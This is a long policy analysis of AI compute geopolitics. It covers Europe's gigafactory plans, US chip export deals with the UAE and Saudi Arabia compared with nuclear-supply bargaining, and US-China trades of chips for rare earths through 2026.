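Stargate and DeepSeek pointed governments in opposite directions. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as DeepSeek's could in principle do all the computation for training V3 in about 28 hours, though in practice a training run doesn't divide so neatly over that many chips. If DeepSeek's efficiency was what mattered, Europe first needed engineers and companies that could use a few thousand chips well, and building seven huge sites would be a slow and expensive way to get them.

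Supporters of scale can reasonably reply that V3's GPU-hours leave out DeepSeek's earlier research, and that a popular model needs computing power for every answer it gives. If 70% of Europe's demand is for running models, as the industry experts say, cheaper models could increase that demand, since more companies could afford to use them. But this supports building many data centers near customers, whereas the EU's rules reserve half of each gigafactory for training.

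Governments also had political reasons to favor scale. A leader can easily compare €109 billion with $500 billion, and foreign investors will pay for buildings that they expect to rent out. Efficiency is much harder to announce because it depends on a team like DeepSeek's, which no minister can promise by a certain date. India came closest to copying DeepSeek by giving one start-up a few thousand chips, but its minister still began with how many chips the country had.

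### Dependence on American chips

Nearly all these plans rely on American chips. Along with the gigafactory call, the Commission announced letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to give bidders access to hardware. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, points out that relying on American chips is awkward for a program meant to train advanced models without depending on the United States. The Czech bidder, the telecom company CRA, plans to have its servers made in Pardubice, but with Nvidia chips inside. The Commission hopes that steady demand will one day support processors that Europeans design and make.

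Buying chips is imitation in one important sense, because the buyer gets computing power at home, under its own courts, and can use it to train models it did not have before. Comparing chips to nuclear reactors understates this. A government that bought a complete reactor could lose its fuel supply, but chips keep working after their maker stops selling them, as DeepSeek's H800s did.

Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that depends on American ones falls behind if it can't buy the next generation, even if all its existing chips still work. Washington has shown that it might restrict friendly countries too. The worldwide export rule of January 2025 put no limit on chips for America's closest partners, but that group left out ten of the 18 EU states that joined the gigafactory procurement, including Poland, Czechia, Portugal and Greece. A gigafactory of 100,000 chips in any of those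 ten would have needed American approval. The rule never took effect, but Polish officials could not rule out a similar one later.

Copying DeepSeek leads to a different dependence, as Naver found, because the cheapest way to build a good national model is to start from an open one, and many of the best open models are Chinese. An open model is safer than a chip contract in one respect, since nobody can take back the weights once a company has downloaded them. But the company may inherit flaws, such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike reported from R1, and the model's developers may stop publishing new versions.

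Sovereignty is therefore better measured by what would still work if a foreign supplier withdrew than by the size of a plan. Foreign-owned data centers in France would keep running on French electricity until their chips needed replacing. India would still have Sarvam's models. Stargate UK depended on one American company, OpenAI, and when OpenAI paused the project, Britain was left with a memorandum of understanding and the 35 megawatts that Cobalt Park already had.

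## Chips for the Gulf states and the conditions attached

France could buy American chips freely and only had to worry that the United States might later restrict sales. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had the money and energy for very large data centers, but since late 2023 Nvidia had needed an American license to ship them its best chips. In May 2025 Trump toured the Gulf and offered both countries a deal in which his administration would approve the chips if they invested in the United States and protected American technology from China.

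### What each side promised in May 2025

The larger agreement was with the Emirates. The two governments set up a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership," under which the United States would help launch a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The data center would be the start of a 5-gigawatt cluster that would meet American security standards. According to a US Commerce Department statement, G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it and sell cloud services to users within 2,000 miles, an area that holds nearly half the world's people. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

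Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of about $30 billion. The full 5-gigawatt campus would be about four times the size of the one in Abilene.

The official statements included no number of chips. According to the Arab Times, sources told Reuters that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At two kilowatts per chip, as at Abilene, each year's imports would need about a gigawatt of power, which fits a campus that takes five years to complete. Reuters also reported that G42 would get about a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest.

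In return, the Emirates promised to build or pay for data centers in the United States as large as those in Abu Dhabi. They also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to stop anyone from diverting American technology. According to The Straits Times, they agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites as well. G42 had already begun to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. That concession was part of an earlier deal with the Biden administration.

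The investment figures are much larger and much vaguer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists over $200 billion of commercial agreements and an "accelerated" pledge of $1.4 trillion, which the Emirates had made before Trump's visit. Spread over ten years, $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the country's annual output. No government could easily send that much abroad every year, so the sum is best read as an ambition. The pledge also came before the visit, so it cannot simply have been payment for the chips.

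Saudi Arabia made its bargain through one company, Humain, which launched the same month. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Nvidia agreed to supply an initial 18,000 Blackwell chips as part of a plan for up to 500 megawatts over five years, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain later announced plans to build in the United States as well.

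### From the framework to the licenses

The US and the UAE were to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out their agreement and check its progress, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. But Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued no export licenses for the Gulf projects over the summer. Washington was in a strong position during those months, because it had the investment pledges and the Gulf states had no new chips.

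The first license under Trump went to an American company, Microsoft, in September. It allowed the company to send the Emirates newer GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, on top of the equivalent of 21,500 A100s that Microsoft had already accumulated there under earlier licenses. An A100 has a little under a third of the peak computing power of an H100, so the total of 81,900 comes to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

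On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to the Gulf's own companies, allowing G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which BIS would monitor (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Bloomberg). The public summaries do not specify the requirements, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strict they are.

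The approvals were small compared with the planned build-outs. At the rate of Humain's newest order, in which 6,000 chips need 14 megawatts, 35,000 chips would draw about 80 megawatts, or two-fifths of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, so its approval covered less than a tenth of that. Small batches let a supplier see whether a buyer keeps its promises before selling it more.

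### The rule of July 2026

The administration gave up much of that control over the Emirates on 10 July 2026. BIS published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a license. The list includes G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

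Law firms read the rule more narrowly than some newspapers, which reported that chips for the Emirates no longer needed licenses. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens access to conditional license exceptions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes company-by-company approval.

BIS had to write an exception to keep that system. It normally enforces the chip license requirement only for countries in certain restricted groups and for companies with Chinese parents. Moving the Emirates from a restricted group to the one that holds NATO members and other allies would have ended the requirement for every buyer in the country. The exception keeps it for everyone not on the list. The Emirates are now grouped with close allies but face tighter chip controls than the other countries in the group.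 They are also the only member outside the international agreements on export control.

Three terms still give Washington a hold:

- Approval does not cancel the rules on forbidden uses and users, so an approved company can still need a license if, for example, its chips would serve a weapons program.
- Government-owned corporations and contractors do not share the approval of government agencies and have to apply for their own.
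- The two approved Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027. If they don't, they have to apply again to stay on the list.

The last of these is the most unusual. G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times. The change would put G42 more firmly under American law, but it would not move the data centers, the staff or the Emirati officials with influence over both.

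Saudi Arabia got no such rule, and neither did Israel. Humain still depends on individual American approvals.

### Capacity running by late 2026

Eighteen months after the agreements, construction was far behind the announced plans. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon," according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). They were still not online in late October. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that they were due by the end of the year, that outsiders could not tell how far the work had come, and that the later phases existed only on paper.

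Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year. That figure is probably a mistake or counted differently, since every other account, including the ambassador's original *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), gives 200.

| Project | Promise | Position in autumn 2026 |
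|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of the year, and later phases under redesign |
| Chips for the Emirates | Up to 500,000 a year, according to Reuters' sources | First shipments arrived by May, with no license needed by approved companies from July |
| Humain with Nvidia | 500 MW over five years | A cloud service in operation, 14 MW more to install from the fourth quarter, 70 MW planned for 2027 |
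| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First systems running in August |

Saudi Arabia's plans were smaller, but it was the first to show new computing power in use. Humain received its first Nvidia shipment around the end of 2025, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported that its Nvidia-based cloud was serving government and business customers by September 2026, and The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reported that chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, were also running. The power capacity of these systems is unclear but probably small, because Humain presented 84 megawatts in October as a major expansion. It aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030.

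Humain plans to set aside 50 of the expansion's 84 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. The companies have yet to sign final agreements for anything beyond the first 14 megawatts.

Electricity will also limit the pace in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centers used 3. One gigawatt running all year needs 8.8 terawatt-hours, and the full campus would need 44, a quarter of the national total. The government is building a solar and battery complex that should deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. Together they would supply less than half of the campus. The later phases are planned for several sites, which adds to the difficulty because each site needs its own grid connection and cooling.

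### Two arguments from the nuclear trade

Exporters of nuclear technology have long had to decide whether selling to a state makes it more dangerous or easier to control. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist, argues in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that a supplier can use assistance to limit what a state builds on its own. A country that can rely on imported reactor fuel has less reason to learn to enrich uranium, and the supplier can insist on inspections and threaten to stop deliveries.

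In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two steps that can also produce material for a bomb. They now get electricity from four South Korean-designed reactors. The ambassador cited this record to defend the AI agreement, saying in UAE Perspectives that the civil nuclear program has "strict safeguards."

Eliza Gheorghe is less optimistic about suppliers. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she argues that when suppliers compete without a cartel to restrain them, buyers can play them off against one another and get weaker conditions. Great powers can resist this, but less effectively when their rivalry is intense.

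A small example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose American chips are worth 10 to a buyer beyond their price. If the buyer has no other source, it will accept any conditions whose total burden is less than 10. Gheorghe's point is that if the buyer could get Chinese chips worth 6, it would accept only conditions with a burden of less than 4. Gibbons's point is that if the buyer's only alternative is a homemade version worth 3, the supplier can ask the buyer to give up that version, as long as the total burden of all the conditions is less than 7.

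In 2025 China could offer Gulf buyers little alternative to American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. Neither number comes near 500,000 a year. AMD and Qualcomm compete with Nvidia for Saudi orders, but all three need approval from the US government, which can therefore control the supply much as a monopolist would.

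Gheorghe's argument would thus predict the strict terms of 2025. It explains less well why they loosened in July 2026, since no rival supplier had appeared with comparable chips. The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' support for the American war against Iran, which suggests that a buyer can win easier terms from a monopolist if it has something else the monopolist wants. According to the Journal, the Emirates had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and Emirati officials then went directly to the White House to ask for a better trade status.

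Fear of competition may still have mattered, even if the competition was weak. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that the Gulf would turn to Huawei if Washington refused it chips. An official who believes this will ask for less in return for chips than the Gulf states would actually give.

Gibbons's argument only partly fits the purpose of the Gulf terms. The promise to cut AI ties with China most resembles the promise not to enrich uranium, but it ruled out a second supplier rather than a homegrown capability. Abu Dhabi's research institutes have trained their own models for years, including one called Falcon, and no published term stops them from training larger ones on the new chips.

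The nuclear comparison also fails in other ways. A country can renounce enrichment and keep its reactors because enrichment is a separate step, but chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a model for military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites on behalf of many governments, while only the United States checks the Gulf's chips. US leverage also takes effect more slowly than a fuel supplier's, because chips keep working after deliveries stop.

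The biggest difference between reactor exports and chip exports is the supplier's aim. The United States helps other countries with reactors partly so that fewer of them will be able to make a bomb. It approved the Gulf chips to promote what the Commerce Department called "continued American AI dominance," so it wanted more countries to use American AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" and the approvals a precedent for later deals.

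The effect of assistance is in dispute even in the nuclear field. Fuhrmann found in 2009 that states receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. If chip sales work the same way, the conditions attached may matter less in the long run than the skills and ambitions that come with the chips.

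### The objections in Washington

Critics worried first that the technology would reach China. G42's licenses had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule leaves no room for debate inside the administration, because officials no longer review each sale. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that help against Iran does not prove the Emirates can keep a data center secure.

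Officials answer that the Emirates run a serious export control system and that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. Sacks argued in 2025 that inspectors can visit a site and count the AI servers, which come in racks weighing about two tons. That is a good answer to the fear of smuggling, at least on a large campus, but it doesn't address remote access, because a Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi without moving any racks. To detect that, inspectors would need customer records, and the public terms don't show whether they get them.

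Others object to putting so much advanced computing power outside the United States. The reply is the promise to match every Emirati data center with an American one of the same size. Matching protects total American capacity, but it reduces the American share of the world's computing power if that share starts above half. For example, if the United States hosts 15 of the world's 20 units of compute (75%) and the United States and the UAE each add one, the United States then hosts 16 of 22 (73%).

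How much this matters depends on what is scarce. If electricity is the limit, chips that go to Abu Dhabi might otherwise have waited years for power, because projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid. If chips are the limit, each one shipped to the Gulf is one fewer in Texas. It also depends on whether one counts compute by its location or by who controls it, since American companies will operate and use much of the Gulf's capacity. That capacity would still be exposed to missile attacks and changes of policy in Abu Dhabi.

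Four days before Trump's inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. In financial disclosures for 2025, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that Tahnoun is behind both G42, which got license-free chips, and MGX, whose license applications the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review." Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing that the arrangement could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme."

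Kessler replied at the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with the Trump family or with World Liberty's executives. His answer covers only his own conversations, so it does not rule out influence at higher levels. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

It is unclear whether the Emirati investment in World Liberty helped the country get chips. The Emirates had lobbied for them since the Biden years, and Saudi Arabia received the same approval as the Emirati firm G42 on the same day in 2025, so the investment was not needed for that approval. Saudi Arabia isn't a clean comparison, though, because its sovereign wealth fund had put $2 billion into a firm run by Trump's son-in-law. In July 2026 the Emirates got much more than the Saudis did. Their part in the war or the investment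 in World Liberty could explain the difference.

### Reactions abroad

China's response to the Gulf governments was mild. In May 2025 its Commerce Ministry protested against the American warning about Huawei's chips and said that anyone who helped to enforce it might be breaking Chinese law. In principle that could cover a Gulf company that dropped Huawei to please Washington, but Beijing does not appear to have used the threat against one. China buys a large part of the Gulf's oil, which gave it good reason to hold back. Huawei responded commercially with a small offer of chips, which gave the Gulf states little to bargain with.

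Other countries in the region tried to get similar deals or data centers, imitating the Emirates rather than the United States or China. Saudi Arabia openly competes with the Emirates for AI investment and wants to become the world's third-largest AI hub. In December 2025 a Qatari state company announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with Brookfield, the Canadian investor that is also building in France.

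When Emirati officials asked for better treatment, they pointed to India, whose trade benefits improved after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016. Saudi Arabia and other governments can now point to the Emirates in the same way, and an administration that wants their help may find it hard to refuse.

Iran reacted with hostility. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* portrays the bargain as a surrender of sovereignty and argues that Abu Dhabi made its data centers targets by tying them to American forces. The newspaper supports the Iranian government, so the article reflects Iran's attitude but is unreliable on the state of the campus. The site does lie near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

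### A program received

The Gulf states got both concessions and a program, whereas a state that bargains for restraint gets concessions for limiting its program. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the observing state gives its rival concessions to stay at w_T(0), but the United States was helping the Emirates move toward w_T(1) and charging for it. The Emirates also promised to pay for equal capacity in the United States, so the agreement was meant to add compute on both sides.

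The deal may have kept the Emirates from building with Chinese chips, but they gave up much less than they received. Huawei had only a few thousand older chips to offer, while Washington approved 35,000 Blackwells for G42 alone. The reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year does not restrain the Emirates, since they could not have bought anywhere near that many elsewhere.

The deal restrains China, because Chinese AI companies lose a possible place to rent computing power and Huawei loses a rich customer. Washington achieved this mild form of denial by offering access to chips instead of imposing an export ban. This approach is also easier for other governments to accept, because they get something in return.

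The Emirates' ties with China resembled the latent capacity to build nuclear weapons, which some states trade for concessions. G42's Huawei equipment and Chinese partners worried American officials, who were willing to supply chips if the company gave them up. But a state can trade away such ties only once. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador reassured Washington by declaring, "We are not hedging," but this also signaled that the Emirates had stopped looking for another supplier. When they wanted better terms that summer, they had their part in the war to offer instead.

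## Bargaining between the United States and China over chips and minerals

The United States sold chips to Gulf buyers on condition that they kept away from China. From July 2025 it also agreed to sell chips to China in return for minerals and money. China had leverage because American factories need metals that come mostly from Chinese refineries. Both governments traded away controls that might have slowed the other's AI program, and neither asked the other to build less.

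### Magnets and the H20

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. On 4 April 2025, China's Commerce Ministry retaliated against the steep tariffs Trump had announced two days earlier by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The United States did not require a license for the H20 chip until five days later. Magnet shipments from China fell so far that Ford stopped a Chicago assembly plant for about a week in May.

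Beijing had used minerals against chip controls before. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the ban was retaliation for President Biden's widening chip restrictions. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American buyers had few other suppliers.

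In Geneva in May 2025, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend its countermeasures. Within weeks each accused the other of breaking the agreement. The United States complained that Chinese officials were approving mineral export licenses too slowly, and China objected to new American guidance on Huawei's chips. The United States then stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China promised faster licenses and the United States allowed the software sales to resume.

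On 14 July Nvidia said the US government had promised it licenses for the H20, three months after blocking the chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the next day that the sales were part of the deal over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for minerals, called the H20 a negotiating chip that Washington had used in Geneva and London. Washington had thus offered the H20 in exchange for magnets, and it put no limit on the models that Chinese companies could train.

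Bessent's July account is evidence that the April requirement was partly leverage in the trade dispute. It is not conclusive, because an official who has just made a concession has reason to say he had planned to trade it all along.

### The revenue share and Beijing's refusal

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China in return for export licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. China was not a party to the deal and promised nothing.

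Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on export licenses, forbids fees for license applications. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in sales that it had called a security risk in April.

But few of the sales happened. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over whether the H20 contained hidden functions that could locate it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. American lawmakers were then proposing to make companies track exported chips, so the suspicion had some basis, but it also suited a government that wanted its companies to buy from Huawei. Officials discouraged purchases over the following weeks, and in September they reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. The Financial Times reported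 that Chinese leaders had taken offense at Lutnick's remark that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in late October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when Washington imposed the license requirement. A 15% share of the $50 million would be $7.5 million. Judging by these sales, a few warnings from Chinese officials had kept more H20s out of China than the US ban had.

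China's negotiators reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, which Chinese factories could not yet make well. Looser controls would have helped Huawei build better chips, whereas imported H20s would have competed with Huawei's own.

### The October escalation and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China responded by extending its mineral controls to five more rare earths and to goods made outside China that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses.

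These rules were the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American chip controls. The factories that make Nvidia's chips use rare earths, as do the machines inside them, so strict enforcement could have slowed data-center construction in Texas. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and controls on "critical software."

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce of about a year. Trump halved a 20% tariff and suspended the blacklist rule. Xi suspended the October controls and promised to buy American soybeans. Shortly afterwards, China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The export licensing China introduced in April 2025 stayed in place, though China promised to approve exports more freely.

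Trump had suggested he might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, but said afterwards that the subject had not come up. The truce still left both countries' AI programs freer to grow than they had been in mid-October, because China gave up a rule that named military AI as a concern and the United States gave up one that would have cut more Chinese companies off from American technology.

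### The H200 licenses and how many chips arrived

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July. Trump wrote that Xi had reacted well, but he did not mention any Chinese promise in return.

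BIS published the terms in January 2026, replacing a policy of refusing almost all applications with case-by-case review of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for US use. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Because the chips had to pass through the United States, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoided the ban on export taxes.

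The conditions limited how many chips could go to China and who could have them, but not what a Chinese company could train on them, apart from the existing ban on military uses. China was not a party to any of the conditions.

Washington approved far fewer chips than Chinese companies and the chipmakers applied for, and far fewer arrived than it approved. These counts come from different sources and dates.

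| Count | Chips | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | US license records |
| Approved in the same period | 879,868 | US license records |
| Imports that Beijing might allow | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report, July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, November 2026 |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | One unnamed person, November 2026 |

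Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the license records on 19 November 2026 (the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as linked to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The companies dispute such labels, and a cloud provider like Alibaba would use most of its chips for ordinary customers, but the records make it hard to believe that the reviews kept the chips away from firms the Pentagon distrusts.

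The approved chips would have added about 0.9 million H100-equivalents if all of them had arrived. That is nearly what Epoch AI projects for the whole Abilene campus and over 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But the records list the orders as "not shipped," according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). In May 2026 about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Kessler, the Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

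Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began that summer, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan ($300,000) on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 64,000 chips. The true number is probably higher, because the price includes a smuggler's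 markup and the rest of the server, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 600,000. Nvidia may still own much of the Hong Kong stockpile, or the two people who described it may have counted chips that customers had only ordered.

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and the United States began requiring them for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, Nvidia said Washington had assured it that H20 licences would be granted, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare earths. China expanded its mineral controls on 9 October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by blacklisted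 firms.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Officials defended the sales mainly by arguing that they would keep China dependent on American technology. Kessler said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Huang argued in terms of market share, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

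The argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that engineers there would keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, which does not run on Huawei's chips. Huawei would then have fewer customers, less revenue and less feedback, so its chips would improve more slowly. American companies would earn money to spend on research, and Washington could still cut off the supply in a crisis.

Opponents of the sales in Congress and parts of the administration argue that China would use the chips to train models now, whatever happens to Huawei in five years, and that some of those models may serve its military. They add that Beijing will build up Huawei in any case, so the United States would be giving a rival computing power in the hope of weakening a company backed by the Chinese state.

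Much of the disagreement depends on whether an Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. Suppose Chinese companies want 1 million chips, Huawei can make only 200,000 (Kessler's upper estimate for 2025), and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips are equally good. If Nvidia sells 500,000, Huawei still sells all of its own, and China has 700,000 chips instead of 200,000. Huawei loses sales only if Nvidia sells more than 800,000.

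China was probably below that point in 2026. Applicants sought 3.4 million chips in six months, and though some requests were surely inflated, Huawei would have had to multiply its 2025 output many times to meet even half of them. The 879,868 approvals therefore suited neither policy, since they were enough to help Chinese developers but too few to take many customers from Huawei. Supporters of keeping China dependent on American chips should want to sell several million, while those who fear a faster rival should want to sell none.

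The dependence argument could hold even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, because software habits can last. There is also good evidence that Chinese companies still prefer American hardware. By the end of October 2026 the unofficial price of an H200 server had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that needs no special approval, for over $35 billion. But that preference had survived years of controls, so this evidence doesn't show that sales were necessary to preserve it.

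The claim about research money looks weaker. After Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-center revenue the next year. Kress answered that the company had enough backlogged orders for its newest chips that the rules would not reduce its total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an interest in calming investors, but if she was right, Nvidia can pay for its research without sales to China, and each chip sold there is one fewer for a customer elsewhere.

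Beijing's limits on purchases of American chips are a problem for both supporters and opponents of the sales. According to The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they might receive limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training but should use Chinese chips first for inference. Under such a rule, Nvidia supplies only what Huawei can't, so its chips displace almost no Chinese ones and add to China's total computing power, which is what American critics worry about. China also avoids most of the dependence that American officials promised the sales would create, which was the purpose of the rationing.

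The critics also have to explain why so few chips arrived. Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the real obstacle to sales was that the Chinese had "been slow to buy", not export controls (*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026)). If several companies received 10,000 H200s each, the total was probably below 100,000, or less than half a percent of the world's computing power. Each company would still have had enough for a cluster five times the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3. The sales helped China's AI program much less than the approvals suggested, and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad probably mattered more.

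Beijing could also use refusal to bargain. By leaving H200s in Hong Kong, it could show that it would not offer much for old chips and wait for better ones. Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the best. If the United States always sold chips that were two generations old, China's legal imports would stay behind America's own chips, but each new release would let China train larger models than before.

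### A trade that left both programs running

The table sets out each move by what one side offered and what it asked for.

| Move | Offered | Asked in return | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth licensing, April 2025 | Nothing at first, then faster licenses | Lower tariffs, and later fewer technology controls | None |
| H20 licenses, July 2025 | Sales of a chip that Washington had blocked | Magnets | None |
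| Revenue share, August 2025 | Licenses for Nvidia and AMD | 15% of their sales in China | None |
| Busan truce, October 2025 | Suspension of the American blacklist rule and lower tariffs | Suspension of China's mineral controls, and soybean purchases | None |
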